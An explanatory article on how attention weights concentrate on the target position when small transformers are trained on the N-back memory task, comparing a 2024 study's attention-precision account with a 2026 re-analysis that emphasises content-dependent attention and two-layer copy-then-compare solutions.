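# How attention comes to concentrate on the relevant earlier positions when a transformer is trained on a memory task

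## Attention, the N-back task and how concentration is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes a sequence of tokens (letters, words or pieces of words), and at each position it can use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Attention gives every position within reach a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Before training, the weights are nearly equal. If the task depends on one or a few earlier positions, training usually shifts most of the weight onto them.

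Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 24 letters. For each letter, the model had to report whether it matched the letter a fixed number of steps earlier, for instance three. After each pass through the training data, they plotted the model's attention as a grid, with a row for each letter's position and a column for each position it can attend to. At first, attention was spread almost evenly across each row, so the 24th letter gave each position about one twenty-fourth of its attention. Over ten passes, attention concentrated on the position three steps back, forming a diagonal line in the grid.

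### How a head distributes its attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation, and later models keep its recipe for attention. The network first turns each token into a vector. It then multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likens the query to a request, the keys to addresses and the values to the contents stored there. For a query at position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the computation runs

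$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The attention map is the table of all the weights, with one row per query. Usage of "attention score" and "attention weight" varies, and Gong and Zhang call the weight after the softmax the "attention score".

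The sums stop at position $i$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, the model could copy later letters instead of predicting them. Each position can also attend to itself, so attention at the fourth letter is divided among four positions, and at the 24th among 24.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Raising a position's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to any other position by $e$, or about 2.7. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for the 64-dimensional heads that Vaswani and colleagues used. Random gaps of that size would put nearly all the weight on an arbitrary position before the model had learned anything. They suspected that gradients would then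 be extremely small, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

Attention starts out nearly uniform for a related reason. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has an upper limit that depends on the size of the query and key matrices and the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Training usually begins with small random matrices, so the scores are close together and the weights are nearly equal. Many networks also keep the vectors at a fixed length, so their attention can concentrate only if the matrices grow.

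One set of query, key and value matrices makes up a head. A layer runs several heads side by side (eight, in the original model), usually followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every head and feed-forward network reads from this vector and adds its result to it, and later layers can use whatever earlier ones have added. The paper also points out that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its value matrix and an output matrix separately determine what information it passes on, so a head can attend to exactly the right position and still pass on nothing useful.

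Nothing in the dot product depends on the order of the tokens, so the network needs a position code. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a second vector built from sine and cosine waves of the position number. Other models learn the position vectors, or rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (rotary codes), or subtract a penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi). In a simple model the score then splits into two parts, which Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, writes as

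$$s_{ij} = c(x_i, x_j) + p(i-j).$$

The content term $c$ depends on which two tokens the head compares, and the position term $p$ depends on how far apart they are. If the same letter occurs at two earlier positions, both get the same content term, so only the position term can make the head attend more to one than the other.

### The N-back task

Wayne Kirchner devised the N-back task in 1958 to study short-term memory in people. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave a version of it to language models. The small-transformer experiments use their format, a sequence of 24 letters drawn from 20 consonants, with 8 matches and 16 non-matches. A letter is a match if it is the same as the letter N steps before it. That earlier position is the target position, whether or not the letters match. The example below shows a short sequence for N = 2.

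| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | k | r | k | t | r | t |
| Letter two back | none | none | k | r | k | t |
| Correct answer | no match | no match | match | no match | no match | match |

The fifth letter, "r", is a lure, an item that repeats an earlier letter at the wrong distance. Its target is the "k" at position 3, so the answer is "no match", although an "r" did appear three steps back. Anyone who answers "match" whenever a letter looks familiar gets positions 3 and 6 right and position 5 wrong.

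People also make more mistakes on lures than on ordinary non-matches. In *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007) tested 132 students. On the 3-back version, the students correctly rejected about 75 per cent of ordinary non-matches but only 64 per cent of lures, which in that version repeated the letter two steps back. Lures are useful in research on transformers too, because they distinguish a model that tracks how far back a letter appeared from one that only detects repeats.

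To do the N-back task, a model has to retrieve the letter N steps back and compare it with the current one. An attention map is more direct evidence of the retrieval than of the comparison. A language model given the task in a prompt must also work out N from the instructions. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weaker models given 2-back instructions answered as if the task were 1-back. When a model is trained from scratch on a single N, the training answers determine the rule.

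Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick here, because a model that always answers "no match" gets 16 letters out of 24 right. Most of the N-back literature therefore reports sensitivity, written d'. Two rates go into it: the hit rate, which is the share of matches that get the answer "match", and the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches that get the same answer. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

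where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. These correspond to 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2: the internal signal behind the answers averages two standard deviations higher on matches than on non-matches. A value of 0 means that the two are indistinguishable. Moving the threshold for saying "match" raises or lowers both rates together and leaves d' where it was, provided the signal is normally distributed with the same spread on both kinds of trial. Where that fails, d' drifts somewhat with the threshold.

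### Target weight and attention entropy

Two measures describe how far attention has concentrated. The first, the target weight, is the attention weight on the target position, $a_{i,i-N}$ in N-back. It is the more direct measure, but the researcher has to know where the target is. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary text often has no single right position to look at.

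Attention entropy needs no such knowledge. For one row of the attention map it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij},$$

which is 0 when one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ positions share it equally. The maximum is about 1.39 for four positions and 3.18 for 24. Gong and Zhang added up the entropies of all 24 rows, a total that comes to about 54.8 for perfectly uniform attention, with the late rows contributing most of it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a study of image models, instead divides by $\ln n$, so that the measure runs from 0 to 1 however many positions there are.

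Dividing the entropy by its maximum can reverse a comparison between positions. Suppose the target has an attention weight of 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other positions. The raw entropy is 0.43 at position 4 and 0.64 at position 24, so attention looks more diffuse at the later position. After the division, the values are 0.31 and 0.20, and attention looks sharper at the later position.

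Entropy also doesn't depend on where the attention falls, so a head that puts all its weight on a lure has an entropy of 0 and a target weight of 0. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the attention maps over a batch of sequences before computing the entropy. This is harmless in their synthetic task, because the relevant positions are the same in every sequence. But if a head selects positions by their content, those positions vary between sequences, and the average of many sharp maps can be almost flat and have high entropy.

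### The softmax margin rule

A short calculation links the scores to the target weight. Let $K$ other positions compete with the target, and let each of them score at least $D$ below it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the target's own term leaves 1 plus at most $K$ terms of size $e^{-D}$ in the denominator, so

$$\text{target weight} \ge \frac{1}{1 + K e^{-D}}.$$

Gong states the rule in this general form. It becomes an equality when every competitor scores exactly $D$ below the target, and Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) base their training equations on that case in *The emergence of sparse attention*. To guarantee a target weight of 0.9 against $K$ competitors, the margin must satisfy $D \ge \ln(9K)$. The fourth letter, with 3 competitors, therefore needs a margin of about 3.3, while the 24th, with 23, needs about 5.3. Their starting weights also differ,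 at 1/4 and 1/24.

| Margin D over every competitor | Target weight at position 4 (K = 3) | Target weight at position 24 (K = 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In the right-hand column, the first unit of margin adds about 6 percentage points to the target weight, the third and fourth add more than 20 each, and the gains shrink from the fifth on. Even if the margin grew at a steady pace, the target weight would rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. The softmax itself therefore causes some of the suddenness in plots of attention weights, and determining how much requires looking at the scores.

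Doubling the number of competing positions raises the required margin by only 0.69, but the increases add up over long inputs. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that the gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.69. A gap of that size allows a target weight of up to 0.93 among 24 positions, but no more than about 0.07 among 4,000. They also proved that as long as the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

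### Following attention through training

To see how attention develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's parameters saved during training. Running the same input through successive checkpoints shows what training has changed, because nothing else differs. The most widely used set belongs to Pythia, a family of public language models. According to Baherwani and colleagues, each Pythia run comes with 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

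That spacing limits what researchers can observe. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, measured attention entropy in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on ten fixed passages of 1,024 tokens, and found that the whole decline took place in roughly the first 2 per cent of training, or a little under 2,900 steps. Only 13 of the 154 checkpoints fall in that period, with none between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Experimenters who train small models from scratch can save checkpoints as often as needed. A summary figure for a large model can also level off while individual heads keep changing, so it is important to measure heads individually.

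Researchers have used these tools to study two questions. The first is why concentration develops the way it does. Zucchet and colleagues give a partial explanation. While attention is uniform, the relevant token makes up only a small part of what the model reads, so the training signal for attending to it more is weak. This explains the slow start, but not what makes the margin begin to grow, how long the slow start lasts, or whether attention shifts before the model's errors start to fall or at the same time.

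The other question is what concentrated attention proves about the strategy a model has learned. Gong and Zhang interpreted the diagonal line as evidence of the strategy: the model masters N-back by learning to attend N steps back. Two years later, Gong re-examined the same kind of one-layer model and concluded that attending to the right position, however precisely, is not enough for the model to determine whether the two letters match.

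## A one-layer transformer trained on N-back (2024)

Gong and colleagues ran the experiment that produced the diagonal line to explain a weakness they had found in ChatGPT. They had given GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 50 letter sequences at each of N = 1, 2 and 3, one letter at a time. Its sensitivity (d') fell steeply as N rose, to about 1 at N = 3. They had chosen a d' of about 1 as the mark of a capacity limit, so they put the model's working memory capacity at about 3. People's performance also typically drops at N = 3. Giving the model feedback after each letter, or asking it to reason step by step, left the limit at about 3, while adding noise symbols to the letters lowered the limit. GPT-4 did far better, but testing it beyond N = 3 was too expensive.

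Such a limit is puzzling in a transformer, which doesn't have to remember the letters because all 24 stay in its input and its heads can read any of them at every step. The difficulty must therefore lie in how the model retrieves the letters or what it does with them. Gong and colleagues suggested examining self-attention, and Gong and Zhang did so later the same year.

### The analogy with human attention

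Gong and Zhang took their hypothesis from psychology. *Working Memory Capacity as Executive Attention* (Engle, 2002) reviews the theory that people's working memory depends on a general ability to control attention, which is separate from short-term storage. This ability matters most when something interferes. In *Variation in Working Memory Capacity as Variation in Executive Attention and Control*, Kane, Conway and colleagues give the example of looking for a car in a familiar car park, where memories of earlier visits slow the search. They also describe a study of 135 students who took two kinds of memory test. In one kind, students only had to recall short lists. The other added a second task, such as checking sums, between the items. Only the tests with a second task independently predicted how well the students solved unfamiliar reasoning problems. Kane, Conway and colleagues attribute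 the difference to attention control.

Psychologists still disagree about the theory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory and Attention*, called the term "executive attention" ambiguous. He accepted that people who score well on memory tests also tend to control their attention well, but concluded that experiments in which people remember things and control their attention at the same time are evidence against a shared resource. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, still argue that memory tests predict other abilities mainly because they measure attention control.

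"Attention" in this theory means keeping a goal in mind and shutting out distractions, whereas in a transformer it is a set of weights that add up to 1. In both, attention given to one item is unavailable to the others. Gong and Zhang reasoned that a transformer might find it harder to focus on a position as N grows and the position gets further away. They drew this hypothesis from the theory, but the evidence for the theory in people is not direct evidence about neural networks.

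The ChatGPT result also has another explanation, at least in part. Hu and Lewis place GPT-3.5 in a middle tier of models that tend to start with the right task and drift into a different one as their errors accumulate. The best model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the correct letter 99 per cent of the time on 2-back and 93 per cent on 3-back. A small model trained from scratch is given no instructions that it could misunderstand, so any decline in its performance needs a different explanation.

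### The model and its training

Gong and Zhang kept the model small so they could study attention on its own. It has one layer with one head and a causal mask, and it has no feed-forward network or layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. Gong later said that the model also has no residual stream, so all the information used to produce an answer has to pass through the head's weighted average.

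According to Gong and Zhang's conference poster, the model represents each letter and each of the 24 positions as a separate vector of 512 numbers. The head processes these vectors, and a final layer converts its output at each position into two numbers, one for "match" and one for "no match". The larger number determines the answer.

The poster includes a 1-back sequence, "ggxlxxtppclpgjccvvtgdddd". The correct answer is "match" at positions 2, 6, 9, 16, 18, 22, 23 and 24, the usual 8 matches. The "x" at position 5 is a lure, because the previous "x" is two steps back instead of one.

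For each N from 1 to 6, Gong and Zhang generated 800 sequences for training and 200 for testing, using the same procedure as the ChatGPT study. Training adjusted the model's answers at all 24 positions of every sequence, so one epoch (one pass through the training set) covered 19,200 answers. They stopped after 10 epochs, when the training loss had levelled off. They trained 50 separate models for each N so they could check how much the results depended on chance. Most of their analyses cover N = 1 to 3, the range of the earlier studies.

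### How attention moved over ten epochs

In the 3-back model, the rows of the first attention maps are nearly uniform. The rows for early letters sharpen first, so the diagonal line is clear near the start of the sequence while later rows are still diffuse. By the tenth epoch the line runs through the map, though it remains fainter at late positions. Models trained on 1-back and 2-back develop the same kind of line one and two steps back, respectively.

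Gong and Zhang did not investigate why early positions settle first. The amount of practice can't be the reason, since every sequence contains all 24 positions and the model sees each one 800 times per epoch. Late positions may take longer because targets there have more competitors, so by the softmax margin rule the same lead in attention score gives them less weight.

The lead itself may also grow more slowly at late positions, where the target starts with less weight and the training signal is weaker. Both effects may be present, and only the raw attention scores could separate them.

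The maps also measure attention only once per epoch, so they can't show whether attention began to shift before or after accuracy improved if both changes happened within the same epoch.

### Accuracy at different values of N

The one-layer, one-head models became less accurate as N increased. Gong and Zhang checked this decline with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the models by accuracy and tests whether the ranks differ between values of N by more than chance would explain. The result was H = 38.517, with p below 0.001 and an effect size of 0.248. The effect size matches a standard formula for three groups and 150 models, (38.517 − 2)/(150 − 3), and means that N accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The rest is variation among models trained on the same task, which differ only by chance, for example in their starting parameters.

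Gong and Zhang then compared the groups in pairs with the Mann-Whitney test. The first three columns of figures below are from their paper. The last column is U divided by 2,500, the number of possible pairs with one model from each group of 50.

| Comparison | U | p | Effect size r | How often the model with the smaller N is more accurate (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-back and 2-back | 1825 | 0.0002 | −0.46 | 73% |
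| 1-back and 3-back | 2096 | below 0.0001 | −0.68 | 84% |
| 2-back and 3-back | 1665 | 0.0128 | −0.33 | 67% |

Accuracy generally declines as N increases, but in about one in six pairings of a 1-back model with a 3-back model, the 3-back model is more accurate. When Gong and Zhang extended the task to N = 6, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of N. On such a curve, accuracy drops as much from 1-back to 2-back as it does from 3-back to 6-back.

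Base rates can't explain the decline, because a model that always answers "no match" scores 67 per cent at every N. The first N letters have no target, so their answer is always "no match", and a larger N gives the model more positions it can get right without looking back. Accuracy is a poor measure of how the models handle lures. If the non-matching letters are random, a repeat at any particular wrong distance occurs only about once in 20 letters, so a model could fail on most of these repeats and lose little accuracy.

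Gong and Zhang also trained versions with one or two layers and one, two or four heads. Most of the larger versions scored over 95 per cent at every N, though accuracy fell slightly as N rose. Adding a layer or a few heads removed most of the errors, which suggests that the capacity limit applies mainly to the smallest model. Gong and Zhang, however, took the remaining slight decline as evidence that the limit is inherent in transformers.

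### Target weight, entropy and accuracy

Gong and Zhang plotted the share of correct answers against the target weight for each position at each epoch. The two rose together during training, most clearly for N = 2 and 3. Attention was more dispersed at later positions, which they attributed to interference from the larger number of preceding letters.

Gong and Zhang also calculated the total entropy of the attention map, $H_N = \sum_{i=1}^{24} H_i$, which increased with N while accuracy fell. They inferred that a larger N makes it harder for the model to learn which letter to attend to, and that the resulting dispersion of attention lowers its accuracy.

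These results are correlations, and training time alone could produce the one between accuracy and target weight. The model's value matrix and final layer also improve over the ten epochs, so accuracy and target weight would rise together even if the extra weight contributed nothing to the answers. A better test would compare the 50 models for one N at the same position and epoch, to see whether those with more weight on the target are also more accurate. Changing the attention weights in a trained model and measuring the effect on its answers would be better still. Gong and Zhang ran neither test. The link between entropy and N is even weaker evidence, because it rests on a handful of values of N, and anything else that changes steadily with N would fit just as well.

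Total entropy is also flawed because it includes the first N rows of the map, which have no target. Concentrating attention in those rows does not help the model. The first row contains a single position, so its entropy is always 0. The second can reach ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), and the third can reach ln 3, or 1.10. Together, the rows without a target can therefore add at most 0 nats for N = 1, 0.69 for N = 2 and 1.79 for N = 3.

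Those amounts are small compared with the whole map's maximum of about 54.8 nats, but a trained model's total is much lower than that maximum. A head that puts 90 per cent of its weight on the target wherever there is one, spreads the rest evenly, and attends uniformly in rows without a target would have a total entropy of 12.6 nats for N = 1, 13.0 for N = 2 and 13.7 for N = 3. It attends to its targets equally well in all three cases, so a rise of about 1 nat between 1-back and 3-back needn't indicate any loss of focus, though a much larger rise would. Averaging the entropy over only the rows that have a target would avoid this problem.

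Competition among positions also does not explain why accuracy depends on N. The 24th letter's target has 23 competitors whether N is 1 or 6. Competition can account for the difference between early and late positions, but a decline with N requires another cause, such as a smaller lead in attention score for more distant targets. Gong and Zhang proposed that distance makes focusing harder, but they did not measure the scores.

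### What Gong and Zhang concluded

Gong and Zhang posted the paper in September 2024, revised it in November and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop on behavioural machine learning. The revised version is more cautious, restricting the entropy finding to the one-layer, one-head model and adding a paragraph on limitations. There they acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, which makes direct comparison with large language models difficult, but they don't list as a limitation that their evidence is correlational. They recommend studying how the results depend on the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training settings. They also call for a mathematical proof of why capacity limits arise.

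Their main proposal was that the model masters N-back by learning to attend to "the relationship between the current position and the N-back position". The maps support part of this, because the diagonal line moves to the correct distance when N changes, so the model isn't simply favouring recent letters. But the maps don't show how the model compares the letters at those two positions, a question Gong took up in 2026.

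## The N-back model re-examined: why finding the position is not enough (2026)

In October 2026 Gong, the 2024 study's first author, returned to the one-layer N-back model. The earlier explanation, which Gong now calls the precision account, was that dispersed attention causes the model's errors. Gong tested it on several hundred newly trained models and found that attending to the right position was useless unless attention also changed with the letters at the positions compared.

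### Retraining the one-layer model

Gong kept the same architecture but changed the training. Gong and Zhang had reused the same 800 sequences for ten epochs. Gong generated fresh sequences at every training step, 32 at a time, for up to 30,000 steps, and ended a run early if its loss on separate validation sequences stopped improving. A full run covers 960,000 sequences, 120 times as many as the earlier models processed, even counting repeats.

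Gong trained 300 models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6, each from a different random seed. In another 420 models, Gong varied the size of the vectors, the amount of training data or the weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. These variants make it less likely that the results depend on one set-up.

Much longer training did not remove the decline. Across the 300 models, average d' fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. If misses and false alarms are equally common, those values correspond to about 91 and 86 per cent correct. A shortage of training sequences therefore can't be the main reason one-layer models get worse as N grows.

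### A proof with two letters

Suppose the alphabet has only two letters, A and B, and a head always gives half its attention to the current letter and half to the target. The head's output is then half of one value vector plus half of another. Because the final layer is linear, the score for "match" minus the score for "no match" is a sum to which each letter contributes independently of the other. We write $f$ for the current letter's contribution and $g$ for the target's. The last column of the table uses the made-up values $f(A) = 4$, $f(B) = 1$, $g(A) = 2$ and $g(B) = 0$.

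| Current letter | Target letter | Correct answer | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | match | f(A) + g(A) | 6 |
| B | B | match | f(B) + g(B) | 1 |
| A | B | no match | f(A) + g(B) | 4 |
| B | A | no match | f(B) + g(A) | 3 |

The two match totals add up to $f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B)$, and so do the two non-match totals. In the example, both sums are 7. To answer every case correctly, the model would need a threshold below both match totals and above both non-match totals. The match totals would then add up to more than twice the threshold, and the non-match totals to less than twice. Since the sums are equal, no such threshold exists. In the example, a threshold of 5 gives the right answer for three of the pairs but wrongly rejects BB.

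Changing the split between the two positions only rescales $f$ and $g$. Letters elsewhere in the sequence add contributions that shift all four totals by the same amount. Extra heads in the same layer don't help if their attention is also fixed, because their outputs are added together too. A residual stream would only add a second contribution from the current letter.

With 20 letters, the proof takes a slightly weaker form. Every letter is equally common at each position on match and non-match trials, so the average total is the same on both, but the spread can still differ. In the example, totals range from 1 to 6 on matches but only from 3 to 4 on non-matches, so a high threshold would catch some matches without any false alarms. Gong notes that a model with fixed attention can keep a little sensitivity in this way.

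The comparison must therefore take place in the attention weights. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it can depend on two letters jointly, which a sum of separate contributions cannot. Suppose that at position 4 the target's score exceeds each of its three competitors' scores by 1 when the letters differ and by 3 when they match. The target's weight is then 0.48 on non-matches and 0.87 on matches. If the target has a value of 1 and the other positions have values of 0, the weighted total equals the target's weight, and a threshold of 0.7 separates matches from non-matches.

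Real models need a less direct arrangement. Without a residual stream, an item's contribution depends only on its letter and its position in the sequence. Each position is the target for one query and a competitor for others, so the item there can't contribute 1 as a target and 0 as a competitor.

Gong's general result covers any such arrangement. Let $r_i$ be the total for the query at position $i$, $a_i$ the row of attention weights behind it, $\bar a$ any fixed row of weights, and $u_{\max}$ the largest contribution a single item can make. Then

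$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{non-match}]\bigr| \le u_{\max}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{match}}\lVert a_i - \bar a\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-match}}\lVert a_i - \bar a\rVert_1\bigr),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between weights. If attention is the same on every trial, setting $\bar a$ equal to it makes the right-hand side zero. How sharply the fixed pattern picks out the target makes no difference.

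### Editing attention in trained models

Gong then altered the attention of the 720 trained models, leaving everything else as it was.

| Change to attention | Resulting d' |
|---|---|
| None | 2.70 at N = 1, 2.18 at N = 6 |
| Fixed mix of the current and target positions | within 0.07 of zero at every N |
| Content term removed from the scores | within 0.04 of zero |
| Position term removed from the scores | between −0.28 and −0.03 |
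| Only the model's own weights on the current and target positions kept | 0.63 at N = 1, 1.32 at N = 6 |

The fixed mix puts all the attention on the two positions that matter, so it would look nearly ideal by the standard of the 2024 maps. But with it, the models perform no better than chance. Removing the content term has the same effect, because in both cases attention depends only on distance.

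Performance after such an edit might collapse simply because the model's value matrix and final layer, which developed alongside its original attention, receive unfamiliar input. The proof largely answers this objection for the fixed mix and the missing content term, since no final layer could recover more than slight sensitivity from either kind of attention. It does not cover the missing position term. A model retrained without that term could still beat chance by learning to detect repeats, because the current letter has always occurred before on a match trial but only sometimes on a non-match trial. However, it could not distinguish a repeat at distance N from a lure.

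The last row shows what happens when a model keeps only its own weights on the current and target positions. Those weights still respond to content, so the model retains some sensitivity, but at N = 1 its false-alarm rate rises from 3 to 67 per cent. The faint weights in the rest of the map, which look like noise around the diagonal, are therefore part of how the model computes its answer.

If the models work by shifting attention, those that shift it more should perform better. For each of the 300 main models, Gong measured how much the target weight differed between match and non-match trials. The size of that difference correlated with d' at 0.62 (Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1). The correlation pools models trained on different N, so part of it may arise because both quantities change with N. The edits are stronger evidence because they change attention directly.

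The direction of the shift was less predictable. At N = 1, all 50 models attended more to the target when it matched. At N = 4 only 48 per cent did, and at N = 6 only 18 per cent, or 9 models out of 50. The others attended less to the target when it matched. In principle this works just as well, because the final layer can use a low target weight as the sign of a match. The increase in this reversed strategy as N grows is unexplained.

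Averaging an attention map over trials hides this. Suppose a third of trials are matches, and one head gives the target a weight of 0.8 on matches and 0.5 on non-matches, for an average of 0.6. A second head that gives the target 0.6 on every trial produces the same diagonal in the averaged map, but its attention carries no information about whether the letters match.

### What became of the precision account

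The precision account also makes predictions about lures. Since a lure carries the query's letter, only the position term can keep its weight down. The relevant quantity is the position margin,

$$\delta_P = p(N) - p(N \pm 1),$$

the lead that distance N has over a neighbouring distance. If the same letter occurs at both distances, the neighbour receives $e^{-\delta_P}$ times the target's weight. Should blurred positions be the cause of the decline, the margin ought to shrink as N grows, and models with larger margins ought to make fewer lure errors.

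Neither prediction held when Gong split the scores of the 300 models into their two terms. The margin was 4.5 at N = 1, rose to 6.7 at N = 5 and dropped to 3.6 at N = 6. Even at 3.6, a neighbour with the same letter gets less than 3 per cent of the target's weight. Across models, the margin had almost no correlation with lure false alarms (−0.03) or with d' (−0.05). The prediction about lures is loose, because it compares weights on two different trials, and a matching letter that takes most of the attention also changes the softmax denominator. The finding that the margin doesn't fall steadily with N doesn't depend on that comparison.

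Sharper attention did not help either. Gong divided all the attention scores by 0.67 before the softmax, which widens every gap between them by half. d' fell from 2.70 to 2.20 at N = 1 and declined at every N up to 5, although it should have risen on the precision account. At N = 6, sharpening gained at most 0.06. The final layers had not been trained with the sharper weights, which may account for some of the loss. Still, the result goes against the causal reading of the 2024 correlation, that accuracy rose because attention became more concentrated.

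Competition between positions does matter to these models, though, as Gong found by training versions with other ways of turning scores into weights. One replaces the softmax with sigmoid attention, which *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) defines as

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ij} + b)}},$$

with a constant $b$ chosen in advance. Each weight depends only on its own score, so the weights need not add up to 1 and a high score at one position takes nothing from the others. Another version, top-k attention, keeps only the k highest scores. Both raised d' and flattened its decline with N. Scalable softmax, a variant designed to counter the spreading of attention over long inputs, did not flatten it.

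One possible reason sigmoid attention succeeds is that the total amount of attention can itself signal a match. Under softmax that total is always 1, so the model can only detect where the weight has moved. This would fit Gong's conclusion that softmax competition limits the one-layer model. Gong attributes the decline with N to how attention responds to content rather than to blurred positions, but does not explain why that response should help the model less as N grows.

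The theory of softmax dispersion doesn't explain why performance falls as N increases. Veličković and colleagues trained a head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention stayed sharp at those sizes and spread out only when the sets were larger. Their theorem is about growing inputs, but N-back sequences have 24 letters in both training and testing.

Networks without softmax attention can show the decline too. Gong trained several that read the sequence letter by letter and carry forward a memory of fixed size. One of these, an LSTM, solved every N with a d' of at least 7.9 when its memory held 512 numbers, but with 32 numbers its d' fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased. In a selective state-space model, where the current input controls what the network keeps, d' fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence that softmax is responsible.

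### Copying the letter forward, then comparing

A second layer offers a way round the two-letter proof. The first layer copies the letter from N steps back into the current position, and the second compares it with the letter already there. In the first step, a head needs only a position term. If $P_i$ is the vector for position $i$, its score can take the form $\beta\,P_i^{\top} R\,P_j$, with a matrix $R$ that makes the score highest at $j = i - N$. When the product there, before multiplication by $\beta$, exceeds every other by at least $g$, the softmax margin rule gives the target a weight of at least

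$$\frac{1}{1 + L e^{-\beta g}},$$

where $L$ is the number of positions within reach. Larger parameters increase $\beta$ and bring the weight as close to 1 as necessary. This is fixed attention of the kind that reduced the one-layer models to guessing. It becomes useful here because the residual stream now holds both letters at the same position, and the network has another step in which to compare them.

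Adding the two letters is not enough to tell whether they match. If A is coded as +1 and B as −1, the sum is 2 for AA, −2 for BB and 0 for either mixed pair, so no single threshold separates matches from non-matches. A feed-forward network can separate them by the absolute value of the sum. An attention score can instead multiply the two letters, which gives +1 for both matches and −1 for both non-matches. Gong trained models without feed-forward networks, so the second attention layer had to make the comparison. It could do so, for instance, by having position $i$ attend to itself more when its two letters agree. At this stage, the letters at other positions are no longer candidates for the target, whatever the value of N.

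The results below are ranges over N = 1 to 6. The last column converts d' into the percentage of correct answers, assuming a neutral threshold.

| Model | d' | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual stream | 2.15–2.67 | 86–91% |
| Two layers, learned position vectors | 6.4–7.2 | over 99.9% |
| Two layers, sine and cosine waves | 5.4–5.8 | 99.7–99.8% |
| Two layers, rotary codes | 4.5–5.9 | 98.8–99.8% |
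| Two layers, ALiBi or no position code | 1.3–1.8 | 74–82% |
| Two layers, one model for every N, with a cue for N | 7.7–7.8 | over 99.9% |

At the top of this scale, large differences in d' correspond to very few errors, so the gap between 6.4 and 7.7 means little in practice. With suitable position codes, the decline with N disappears. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, April 2026) had reported that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. According to Gong, that model used rotary codes. The slight decline that remained in the larger models of 2024 therefore did not come from a limit inherent in transformers, which Gong and Zhang had supposed was the cause. Pretrained language models have many more than two layers but still fail at N-back, and explaining why requires separate evidence.

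ALiBi fails because, among positions with equal content, it always gives the most recent one the highest score. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, designed it so that language models could read texts longer than those they had trained on. It subtracts $m(i-j)$ from each score, where the slope $m$ is fixed for each head before training. For a model with eight heads, they used slopes from 1/2 down to 1/256. With a slope of 1/2, a target three steps back starts 1.5 behind the current position, and training cannot make the position term peak at distance 3. Using no position code is no better, because it treats all distances equally.

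Press and colleagues also describe how an earlier model, T5, learns a separate adjustment for each distance up to a limit. This adjustment could be largest at distance N.

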